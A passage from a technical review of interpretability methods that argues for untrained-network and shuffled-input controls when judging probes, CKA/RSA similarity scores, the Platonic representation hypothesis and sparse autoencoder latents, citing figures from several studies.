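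Acs and colleagues conclude that random networks make poor baselines because probes on them succeed in a different way from probes on trained networks. They prefer to compare with a small LSTM that reads the sentence letter by letter and learns from the same 2,000 examples. The LSTM averaged 85.0%, only 5.4 points below mBERT, while the fully random version of mBERT was 23.4 points below mBERT.

The small letter-reading LSTM shows how well a model could do from the raw text and labels alone, while the random transformer shows what the same probe achieves on the same architecture before learning. The random transformer is worth keeping as a control even though it relies on word identity, because anyone claiming universality has to rule out such simple ways of getting a good score. But the LSTM is the harder baseline to beat, and a study that reported only the 23-point margin would greatly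 overstate the benefit of pre-training for someone who has those 2,000 labels.

Choenni and Shutova (2020), in *What does it mean to be language-agnostic?*, made lookup even harder by training probes on sentences in one language and testing them on a related one, such as Russian and then Ukrainian. The probes had to predict a property of the language, such as whether the object usually follows the verb. On representations from four randomized encoders, the probes did no better than always choosing the most common answer. For the order of verb and object, their macro-averaged F1 score was 0.46, compared with a perfect 1.0 for trained mBERT.

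The change of language probably explains part of this failure, since most of the words are new to the probe. But Choenni and Shutova say that the classifier could not learn from the random representations at all. Another possible reason is that deep random layers give unrelated inputs similar representations, and averaging over a sentence would make this worse. All four trained encoders also scored below the baseline on one property, the position of question particles.

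### Control tasks and selectivity

Using an untrained network as a control changes the representation but keeps the task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) instead kept the trained network and gave the probe a meaningless task of the same form. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags and used that tag in every sentence. For example, "river" might always be tagged as a preposition. No network can have learned these random assignments from text, so the probe has to memorize them.

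Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5. A linear probe got 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered accuracy on real tags. Dropout, a common regularization method that switches off random units during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

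Hewitt and Liang also ran an untrained LSTM on ELMo's word vectors, so the two controls can be compared. These results are for the linear probe, with the control accuracies calculated from the selectivities.

| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

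The second layer of ELMo beats the untrained network by almost 11 points in selectivity but only 0.3 points in accuracy, and with the larger probe its accuracy is 0.1 points lower. Accuracy alone would therefore suggest that training taught the layer almost nothing about parts of speech. The best trained layer also depends on the measure, with layer 1 highest in accuracy and layer 2 highest in selectivity.

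The disagreement comes from the column for random tags. Individual words are easier to recognize in the untrained network, so its probe can tag them largely by memorizing each word's tag. Words are harder to recognize in layer 2, yet the probe there tags almost as accurately. Hewitt and Liang infer that it must be using something that emerged in training. That seems right, because accuracy on the real tags stayed high. Selectivity alone would not have established it, since a layer's selectivity can rise just because words become harder to recognize.

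The controls give much more consistent results on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. The simplest probe scored 79.9% on the untrained LSTM and 89.7% and 84.5% on the two trained ELMo layers, and selectivity was also higher for both ELMo layers.

Control tasks remain in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property. The untrained LSTM's selectivity of 20.6 is a reason for caution. Its word vectors came from training, but its own layers had learned nothing, and a reader could not have known that from the selectivity alone.

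The random labels also have to preserve any shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will recover a solution when patched into the model. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by recognizing position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The control accounts for position but doesn't involve an untrained model.

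*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of the original control task because a word like "love" always has the same tag in it, while in real text "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorize each word's tag and guess for unknown words, which is quite unlike tagging real language.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity ranked probes misleadingly. Its new type of probe reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the study, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe. If it did, a probe should learn random tags equally well from any representation, but in Hewitt and Liang's results,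 a linear probe's accuracy on them ranged from 65% to 76% depending on the representation.

### Description length

Zhang and Bowman had to give the probe less training data to separate trained from untrained networks, and Hewitt and Liang had to use a smaller probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines both ideas in one measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations.

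Their online code works like this. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without any compression, and both sides train the same probe on them. The probe then assigns probabilities to the next block of labels, and a label to which it gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit if p is 0.5 but only about 0.014 bits if p is 0.99. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all the labels have been sent:

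total = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code. A second method, the variational code, also counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, so a complicated probe costs more.

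Description length can distinguish real tags from random ones when accuracy can't. On ELMo's word vectors, before any LSTM layer, a probe was 96.3% accurate on random tags and 93.7% on real ones, because the real tags depend on context and the random ones don't. But the online code took 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. For ELMo's first layer, the variational method pruned the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

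Voita and Titov also replaced ELMo's LSTM weights with random matrices and kept the trained word vectors. Sending the part-of-speech labels took 462 kilobits with the word vectors alone, 294 with the random layers and 192 with the first trained layer. The random layers saved 168 kilobits compared with the word vectors, while the trained layer saved 270. For phrase labels (noun phrase, verb phrase and so on), the random layers saved only 68 kilobits and the trained layer saved 579. Mixing in information from neighbouring words, even with random weights, apparently helps a lot with parts of speech but only a little with phrases.

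Measured by the variational code, however, the random layers achieved 304 of the 578 kilobits saved on the phrases, more than half. Voita and Titov stress that their two codes agree, and both do rank trained layers above random ones in nearly every case. The exception is the second layer on coreference (deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing), where the variational code is slightly shorter for the random layers. But the share of the savings that random layers achieve can differ widely between the two codes, so a margin in bits also depends on the method.

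### Information and ease of extraction

There is a more basic objection to reading probe results as measurements of what a network contains. Let x be a sentence, h the network's activations for it and y the property of interest. The network computes h from x alone, so by a standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality,

I(h; y) ≤ I(x; y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. No network, trained or not, can hold more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does. If different sentences always give different activations, the two sides are equal. This is likely for a wide random network, at least with exact arithmetic. A trained and an untrained network may then contain exactly the same information about y, and the margin between them is zero.

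Hewitt and Liang recognized the practical consequence that a sufficiently powerful probe, given enough data, can learn any task from a lossless representation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* cites this remark as evidence that they probably had the same intuition.

Researchers usually respond by accepting the mathematics and dropping the word "contains". A probe measures how easily a particular kind of classifier can extract a property. An encrypted letter holds the same information as the original for anyone with the key and unlimited time, but other people can't read it. Ease of extraction also matters inside a network, because the next layer can apply only a fairly simple operation to the activations it receives. Voita and Titov account for this with a measure that counts the probe's complexity as well as its errors.

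This reply narrows the claims that probes can support, because ease of extraction always depends on the type of probe and the amount of data. "This network represents parts of speech" has to be restated as something like "a linear probe can predict parts of speech from this layer after 400 sentences". An untrained network is a good control for such claims. It may contain the same information as the trained one, so a difference in their scores shows that training has changed the form of that information.

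### Probe results as evidence for universality

If probes can decode tense and case from ten separately trained language models, they can probably decode them from ten untrained models too, though less accurately. The evidence for shared learning is therefore how much higher probes score on each trained model than on untrained networks of the same design. In the study by Acs and colleagues, probes scored 90.4% on mBERT and 91.8% on XLM-RoBERTa, which was 23.4 and 21.7 points higher than on fully random networks. Both models learned something about word forms, and by similar amounts, which we could not conclude from the trained scores alone.

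A single margin between trained and untrained networks can mislead, because the margin depends strongly on the probe. In Zhang and Bowman's results, it is 3 points or 20 for the same two networks, depending on the number of labelled sentences. A small gain in accuracy near the top of the scale can also be a large reduction in errors. The 3-point margin cuts the share of wrong tags nearly in half, from 6.3% to 3.3%. It is therefore better to report the margin for several amounts of labelled data, using the same probe on both networks, and to include an input baseline such as the lookup table. If the trained networks lead only when labels are scarce, the claim should be that they make the property easier to learn.

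Even a large margin in every network supports only a limited form of universality, because researchers train a separate probe for each network, and each probe can read the activations differently. One network might encode past tense along a single direction, while another spreads it over many directions that depend on the verb. A flexible probe could reach 95% accuracy on either one. This would show that both networks learned to make tense available, but not whether they share a feature or arrange their inputs alike.

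## Measuring similarity between untrained networks

A probe examines one network at a time, so it can't show whether two networks arrange their inputs alike. Similarity scores compare two representations directly and make up most of the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis. But two trained networks can score high because their representations have many units, because they process the same inputs with similar designs, or because they learned the same thing. Shuffling the inputs shows how much of the score comes from the number of units, and scoring a pair of untrained networks shows how much comes from the number of units, the inputs and the design together.

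### Three scores

Suppose two networks process the same n inputs. Call their activation tables X and Y, with one row per input and one column per unit. Linear CKA starts by subtracting each column's mean. It then takes the dot product of every pair of rows, which gives an n-by-n table K for the first network and L for the second. The score is the cosine between K and L, with each table read as one long list of numbers:

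CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The sums run over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA for comparing networks and showed that comparing columns instead of rows gives the same number, ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A.

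Rotating a representation or multiplying it by a constant leaves CKA unchanged. CKA weights each direction roughly in proportion to the square of its variance, so directions along which the activations vary little have little effect on the score. Suppose overall brightness has a variance of 10 and ten other directions have a variance of 1 each. Brightness then has 100/110 of the weight, or 91%, and the score barely reflects the other ten.

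RSA uses a table of dissimilarities, for example 1 minus the correlation between two rows. It leaves out the diagonal, ranks the remaining entries from smallest to largest, and correlates the two networks' ranks:

RSA = corr(rank(D_X), rank(D_Y))

This version ignores the size of the dissimilarities and keeps only their order. Some studies correlate the dissimilarities themselves.

Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap is the measure that Huh and colleagues used for their main results, with k = 10. If N_X(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in the first network, the score is

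overlap = (1/n) · Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

The measure ignores the order of the k neighbours, their exact distances, and everything further away. Huh and colleagues considered this an advantage because they doubted that the exact similarity between a network's representations of an orange and Bill Gates matters.

### Scores for unrelated data

We can see what CKA gives for unrelated data by filling X and Y with independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If both have d columns, XᵀY has d² entries. Each entry is a sum of n products that average zero, and its square averages n, so ‖XᵀY‖² averages nd².

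The off-diagonal entries of XᵀX behave the same way, but each of the d diagonal entries is a sum of n squares, and the square of that sum averages n² + 2n. The total is d(n² + 2n) + (d² − d)n, which simplifies to nd(n + d + 1). Dividing the two averages gives

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd(n + d + 1)) = d/(n + d + 1)

With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated representations score about 0.09 if they have 100 units each, and about 0.5 if they have 1,000. (Subtracting the column means changes this only slightly.)

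The high cosine between K and L comes from their diagonals. With 1,000 units, an input's dot product with itself is about 1,000, while its dot product with another input is typically about 32 above or below zero. Both tables therefore have much larger values on the diagonal than off it, which shows only that every input resembles itself.

RSA avoids this because it leaves out the diagonal. Gröger and colleagues found that its score for unrelated data stayed near zero as the width increased. For neighbour overlap on unrelated data, each network's list is a random choice of k of the n − 1 other inputs. A neighbour in one list therefore appears in the other with probability k/(n − 1), which is also the expected score.

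| Score | Ignores | Unrelated data, 100 units | Unrelated data, 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation, overall scale, most of what happens along low-variance directions | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| RSA with ranks | The size of the dissimilarities | About 0 | About 0 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | Everything beyond the ten nearest inputs, and the order of those ten | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In real networks, units are correlated and some directions vary much more than others. For normally distributed activations the same derivation still works if we replace d by an effective number of dimensions,

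D = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λ are the variances along the representation's principal directions. A thousand equal variances give D = 1,000. The example with brightness and ten other directions gives D = 400/110, or about 3.6, however many units the layer has. With 1,000 inputs the score for unrelated data would then be only 0.004. We therefore can't read the size of the problem off a layer's width.

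Width also distorts the score when two networks really do share something. Let c be the CKA that two equally wide representations would have with unlimited inputs, and let w = d/(n + d + 1). In a simple model where both representations mix a common random signal with separate noise, the measured score is about

w + (1 − w) · c

If c is 0.25 and n is 1,000, the measured score is 0.32 with 100 units and 0.62 with 1,000 units. Gröger and colleagues prove that in this model the score approaches 1 as the width grows and the number of inputs stays fixed. Larger models could therefore appear to agree more only because they are wider.

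### The best of many layers

Researchers rarely know which layer of one network to compare with which layer of another, so they often compare all of them and report the highest score. Huh and colleagues did this for language and vision networks. Two networks with 10 layers each have 100 possible pairs of layers, and two with about 32 layers each have about 1,000.

If the scores for unrelated layers were independent and normally distributed, the best of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Scores of neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real effect is smaller, but deeper networks still get higher best scores. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this with artificial models whose layers contained only random numbers. The best CKA was higher with 128 layers than with 2.

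Correcting the similarity score for each pair of layers separately did not stop the highest corrected score from rising with depth, so the correction also has to account for picking the highest score from many pairs.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues therefore calibrate the number that a study actually reports. For two networks A and B, the procedure is:

1. Compute the score on the correctly paired inputs. If the study reports the best pair of layers, this is the highest score over all pairs.
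2. Shuffle the inputs of network B, using the same shuffle in all its layers, and compute the score again in exactly the same way, including any search for the best layers.
3. Repeat this K times. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles.
4. Sort the K shuffled scores together with the real one, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, τ is the 191st of the 201 scores.
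5. If the real score s is at or below τ, report 0. Otherwise report (s − τ)/(1 − τ).
6. Report a p-value as well, computed as in the test against random networks but with shuffles in their place.

A raw CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and a perfect score of 1 stays at 1. In the model with a common signal, the formula in step 5 would recover c exactly if τ were equal to w, because subtracting w from w + (1 − w)c and dividing by 1 − w leaves c. The actual threshold is a little above w because it marks the top 5% of shuffled scores, not their average, so the calibrated score is slightly too low.

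Shuffling takes little compute because it only reorders the rows and columns of an existing table. On one consumer graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for linear CKA. The calibrated scores closely matched an existing formula that corrects CKA for width. For pretrained image models shown the same 1,024 pictures, the threshold rose with the combined width of the two models (r = 0.88), as the theory predicts.

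The p-values are valid only if the inputs are interchangeable. If the pictures come in groups, such as several frames from each video, the shuffle has to preserve the grouping.

### The Platonic results after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of language and vision with 204 model pairs and 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. They used the best pair of layers, as Huh and colleagues had. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

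| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA without the diagonal | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, the trend in overall structure mostly disappeared, while the trend in shared neighbours hardly changed. Removing the diagonal from CKA corrects for width but not for the search over layers, which may be why that version still showed a trend before calibration. Comparisons between video models and language models gave a similar result, although neighbour overlap rose clearly only for the larger video models.

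Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which networks converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on a common overall geometry. They present it as a refinement rather than a refutation, since two networks with the same geometry would also place the same inputs close together.

The main thing to disappear was the trend. Some agreement in overall structure remained, since all 204 pairs scored significantly above the shuffled level on the global scores as well as the local ones. A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible either. A high correlation can also describe a small rise, which may explain why the raw correlation was 0.86 even though Huh and colleagues saw only a very weak trend with CKA. Their main results used neighbour overlap, so the core of their evidence held up in this test.

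Gröger and colleagues also argue that models agree on which images are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are. They tested this with a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close inputs. Its raw scores were near 1, and calibration reduced them to about zero. This evidence is weaker, because raw scores near 1 suggest that the tables contained little except their diagonals, and such a test could easily miss agreement about distances.

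Brain data also show that inputs can be easy to match between sets of representations that don't share the same overall geometry. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) trained encoders on the brain scans of eight people who saw the same pictures several times. For two of them, the encoded response to one viewing identified the right picture among 515 candidates at least 98% of the time, but the RSA score between viewings was only about 0.6. The training rewarded this kind of matching, so the gap between matching accuracy and RSA score may be larger than in other data.

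### Untrained networks after calibration

It would be easy to conclude that a calibrated score needs no untrained control. But shuffling removes only the agreement that depends on each representation by itself. For linear CKA, the average over all possible shuffles has an exact formula:

average shuffled CKA = √(D_K · D_L) / (n − 1)

Here D_K is (Σ Kᵢᵢ)² / Σ Kᵢⱼ², the effective number of dimensions in the first network's activations for these n inputs, and D_L is the same for the second. The formula doesn't depend on how the two networks relate, so its value doesn't reflect the fact that they saw the same photographs.

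Untrained networks that see the same photographs do relate to each other, because both preserve much of the arrangement of the photographs. The size of this effect is easy to work out for two random linear layers with d units each. If M is the effective number of dimensions in the inputs, their CKA with unlimited inputs is about

d/(d + M + 1)

M is small for photographs relative to their number of pixels, because neighbouring pixels are usually alike and a few broad patterns of light and dark account for most of the variation. Suppose M is 20, the layers have 2,000 units and there are 1,000 photographs. The two untrained layers score about 0.99 and the average shuffled score is about 0.02, so calibration changes almost nothing.

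If the inputs are unstructured and M is 100,000, the same two layers have a true CKA of only 0.02. With 1,000 inputs, their raw score would still be about 0.67, nearly all of it due to width, and calibration would reduce it to almost zero.

This probably explains an experiment by Gröger and colleagues that seems to contradict the point. They passed the same Gaussian random inputs through two unrelated random networks and found that raw CKA rose with width while calibrated CKA stayed at zero. They concluded that passing shared inputs through unrelated networks inflates the score but doesn't produce convergence. The formula predicts a calibrated score of zero when the inputs have far more independent dimensions than the layers have units, so the result doesn't imply that untrained networks would score zero on photographs or sentences.

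The difference between shuffled inputs and untrained networks as controls is clearest with RSA. Its score for shuffled inputs is about zero, so it needs almost no calibration. But a very wide random ReLU layer preserves the rank order of the cosine similarities between inputs of equal norm, and the ranked version of RSA depends only on that order. If similarity is measured by cosines, two such layers would therefore have an RSA score close to 1 before any training.

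| Comparison | What can raise the score |
|---|---|
| Two trained networks, inputs shuffled | Size of the representations, search over layers |
| Two untrained networks, same inputs | The same, plus the inputs, the architecture and the way the weights are drawn |
| Two trained networks, same inputs | All of these, plus learning |

A study needs both untrained networks and shuffles as controls because training can change the effective number of dimensions, and with it how much raw CKA is inflated. In an invented example, two trained networks have a raw CKA of 0.60 and a shuffled threshold of 0.40, and two untrained ones have a raw CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.05. Calibration reverses the ranking, giving the trained pair 0.33 and the untrained pair 0.47. Researchers should therefore calibrate each pair with its own shuffles before comparing the two.

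The surviving agreement about neighbours still needs to be compared with the agreement between untrained networks. The 204 pairs contain only trained models, and the language and vision models that Huh and colleagues list are also trained. Random layers tend to keep close inputs close, so untrained networks probably share some neighbours too.

The nearest-neighbour overlap between two untrained networks may be much lower than their CKA, because small changes in distance can change which neighbours are nearest. A random layer with 2,000 units changes squared distances by about 3%, which could easily swap an image's tenth and eleventh neighbours but would hardly affect CKA. The overlap between an untrained vision model and an untrained language model could be lower still, since one receives pictures and the other captions. A low overlap between those two models would give the Aristotelian hypothesis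 considerable support.

### Removing the similarity of the inputs

Instead of running untrained networks, researchers can try to subtract the inputs' contribution directly. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) treat the similarity of the inputs as a confounder, a common cause that makes two networks' tables alike. They point out that this can make even random networks that compute entirely different functions look similar.

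Their correction uses regression. It predicts each network's similarity table from the table of similarities between the raw inputs, then compares what the prediction leaves over. For a score based on correlation, this amounts to a partial correlation,

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

where r is the correlation between the two networks' tables, and a and b are their correlations with the input table. If r is 0.7 and both a and b are 0.8, the corrected score is only 0.06/0.36, or about 0.17.

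Cui and colleagues used their corrected version of CKA to compare two random ResNets, and to compare a pretrained network with the same network after further training (fine-tuning). The random pair now scored much lower than the trained pair, but it still scored 0.43, so the correction did not remove all the measured similarity between untrained networks.

Part of the remaining similarity may arise because ReLU layers change input similarity nonlinearly. Two wide random ReLU layers both turn an input cosine r into nearly the same curved function g(r). A linear regression on r removes the linear part of g(r) but leaves the nonlinear part, which both networks share. Convolution and pooling can have a similar effect, since they make shifted images similar in every untrained network of the same design but not in the raw pixels.

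The correction can also remove too much. Beaches tend to have blue and yellow pixels in similar places, so a network that has learned to group beaches will have a similarity table that partly resembles the pixel table. Regression would subtract that part even if training had strengthened it. With an untrained pair, researchers can measure how the inputs affect the similarity table instead of having to specify it.

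### Comparing trained networks with untrained ones

Kornblith and colleagues included untrained networks when they proposed CKA in 2019. They trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100 and compared the same layers across networks. In the early layers, networks trained on different image sets had similar representations, but these were much less similar to those of untrained networks. Kornblith and colleagues concluded that these representations require training.

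The comparison supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show how similar two untrained networks are to each other. Trained networks can differ greatly from untrained ones even if every pair within each group gets a perfect similarity score, as in the example of dogs and cars in bright and dim light. Kornblith and colleagues compared untrained networks with one another in an appendix, but presented the results as colour maps without numbers. A complete study would report scores for trained, untrained and mixed pairs.

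Kornblith and colleagues also found that CKA between trained networks approaches 1 as the networks get wider, and took this to mean that wider networks learn more similar representations. But untrained networks should also become more similar with width, since d/(d + M + 1) approaches 1 as d grows. So the rise in CKA is evidence about learning only if it exceeds the rise in untrained networks of the same widths.

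The same issue affects their test of similarity scores. They took ten convolutional networks with the same architecture and different seeds, and checked whether each layer was most similar to the layer at the same depth in another network. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, and linear regression 45.4%. Scores based on canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in two representations that correlate most, reached at most 15.1%.

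Canonical correlation treats two representations as identical if any invertible linear map turns one into the other. When both layers have at least as many units as there are input examples, such a map nearly always exists, even between unrelated representations. This is a good reason to prefer centered kernel alignment (CKA). But matching layers by depth may not require learning, because two untrained networks with the same architecture also shrink and pool the image at the same layers.

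Kornblith and colleagues also looked at which directions two trained networks share, which is more informative than a single similarity score. In the layer just before the output, which averages over image positions, the networks shared about 10 dimensions, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. There is no obvious reason for random weights to produce that number, which suggests that the agreement comes from the labels.

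A network's architecture can still affect the similarity score after training. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compares recurrent networks trained on the same tasks and reports that their CKA scores cluster by architecture. The untrained pair should therefore have the same architectures as the trained pair. For example, a study that compares a trained ResNet with a trained vision transformer should use an untrained ResNet and an untrained vision transformer as its control, rather than two untrained ResNets.

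### Matching single units

Similarity scores for whole representations can't show whether two networks share individual units. To test this, researchers correlate a unit's activations in one network with those of every unit in the other and keep the highest correlation. Shuffling the inputs is almost useless as a control for this test because the correlations that remain are so small. With a million inputs, the correlation between two shuffled units typically has a magnitude of about 0.001, and the highest among 3,000 candidates is only about 0.0035.

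Untrained units that receive the same inputs can match much better than that. If the units are linear and the inputs vary equally along M independent directions, the correlation between two random units is the cosine between their weight vectors. This cosine typically has a magnitude of about 1/√M. If M is 100, the best of 3,000 candidates has a correlation of about 0.35 with the original unit, a hundred times the shuffled level.

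*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2024) uses a random rotation as the baseline for this kind of search. The rotation mixes a layer's units, which removes anything special about individual units. If a unit matches some unit in the other network's real layer much better than it matches any in the rotated layer, the two networks probably share that unit and not just the space it lies in.

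The rotated layer still contains everything the network learned, so this baseline can't show whether training produced the match. Even in an untrained ReLU layer, individual units differ from arbitrary directions, because the ReLU acts on each unit separately and a rotation mixes their outputs. Two untrained networks could also match better before rotation than after it. To show that training produced universal units, researchers would need to repeat the search and the rotation on untrained networks, then compare the drop in matching after rotation with the drop in trained networks.

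## Training sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

Single units in language models often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers looking for features shared across models often compare the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. They can train an SAE on the activations of any network, including an untrained one. Latents from an untrained transformer are about as easy to explain as those from a trained one, according to commonly used automatic scores.

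### Training and scoring

An SAE takes the activations h of one layer at one token, computes a long list of latents z from them, and then rebuilds the activations from the latents:

z = σ(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

The function σ sets most latents to zero. In a TopK SAE, for example, it keeps only the k largest. Training adjusts the weights to bring ĥ close to h. The usual measure of success is explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the activations.

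Each latent has its own column in W_dec, which is a direction in activation space. The SAE therefore describes every activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers hope that these directions are the network's own features. They base this hope on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a layer can represent many more features than it has units if only a few are present at a time.

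An SAE can have hundreds of thousands of latents, too many for people to interpret by hand, so researchers use language models to explain them. One model is given the texts in which a latent is most active and writes a short explanation, such as "the colour black". A model is then tested using only that explanation. In detection scoring, it picks out the texts that activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and it judges whether they are the tokens that activated the latent. The usual score is the probability that a correct example gets a higher rating than an incorrect one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect explanation scores 1.

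A high score means the explanation predicts when the latent is active. A latent that is active only on the word "vegetables" will probably score well, even if the network has learned nothing about vegetables.

### Scores on trained and random Pythia models

Heap and colleagues applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They posted the study in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and gave it a more cautious title when they revised it for ICLR 2026. They compared each trained model with its step-0 checkpoint, with re-randomized versions that had either random or trained embeddings, and with a control that receives fresh Gaussian noise in place of every token's embedding.

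Each TopK SAE was trained on 100 million tokens, with k = 32 and 64 times as many latents as the layer has units. The largest model has 4,096 units per layer, so each of its SAEs has 262,144 latents. The evaluation used 100 latents sampled from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote the explanations and took the tests.

Trained and random networks had similar fuzzing scores at every model size, while the control stayed near chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and random networks, and often far lower for the control.

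Heap and colleagues plot most of these scores as curves, but they also list individual results for 80 randomly chosen latents of the 6.9-billion-weight model, two for each version at every fourth layer. The table shows averages of these results, including the entropy of the tokens that activate each latent, which is 0 if only a single token activates it.

| Network | Fuzzing score, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing score, layers 16–28 | Token entropy, layers 0–12 | Token entropy, layers 16–28 |
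|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Step-0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomized, trained embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Gaussian-noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Each average covers only eight latents, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. But in the deeper layers the random networks score higher than the trained one, and the full curves for this model also show the trained network's scores falling in later layers. Training probably gave these layers latents that are harder to describe in a sentence, so a lower fuzzing score doesn't necessarily mean that a network has learned less.

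Heap and colleagues checked several other explanations for the similarity. Results were qualitatively similar when they trained some of the SAEs on a billion tokens, and when they varied the number of latents and the value of k on the 160-million-weight model. They also trained deliberately poor SAEs, with only twice as many latents as units and k = 4. These SAEs had clearly worse explained variance than the normal ones, but their explanation scores were close.

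A few of the printed examples raise doubts about the score. One latent from a re-randomized network scores 0.946 with the explanation "Polite expressions of gratitude", but in all five example texts it is active on the letters "cou", as in "couple". The explanation may be printed with the wrong texts. If it isn't, a wrong explanation can get a high score.

Another common measure is how much worse the network predicts text when its activations are replaced with the SAE's reconstruction. This is one of the few standard measures that depend on what the network does, but it can't be used for this comparison. A random network predicts text very badly even with its original activations, so a poor reconstruction wouldn't show up as worse predictions.

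### Token entropy

Token entropy did separate the trained networks from the random ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues added up its activation on each token across its top examples and computed

H = −Σ pₜ · log pₜ

where pₜ is token t's share of the total. In trained networks, entropy rises with depth, so deeper latents respond to a wider range of tokens. In random networks it stays low at every depth.

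The printed examples fit this pattern. In layer 28 of a re-randomized network, one latent responds only to the ampersand and gets a perfect score of 1. In layer 16 of the trained network, a latent that responds to house numbers in street addresses from several countries scores 0.957, with an entropy of 0.414. The token "4" also appears in many places that aren't addresses, so this latent must depend on the surrounding words.

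High entropy alone is not a sign of learning, because the latents of the Gaussian-noise control have it too. Those latents respond to unrelated tokens and have no good explanation. High entropy combined with a good explanation is more informative. Nine of the 16 printed latents from the trained network have an entropy above 0.4, and their average fuzzing score is 0.80. None of the 48 latents from the three random networks has an entropy above 0.4. All 16 latents from the control have an entropy above 0.4, but their average fuzzing score is 0.49.

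Heap and colleagues found the same pattern in their larger sample. In random networks, explanations get worse as entropy rises, whereas some latents in trained networks combine high entropy with a high score. The paper presents entropy as a preliminary measure of how abstract a latent is, but it can miss some abstract latents. For example, a latent that responds to "bank" only when it means the side of a river would have an entropy of zero, even though the network needs context to recognize that meaning.

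### Whether random networks preserve or create sparse structure

Heap and colleagues consider two explanations for the success of SAEs on random networks. The text may already have a sparse structure that random layers preserve, or the random layers may create one.

An untrained layer could preserve sparse structure already present in its input. Suppose an input x is a mixture of a few active features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions and z is a vector of mostly zeros. Multiplying x by the layer's weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The same features are active and only their directions have changed, so in principle an SAE can still find them.

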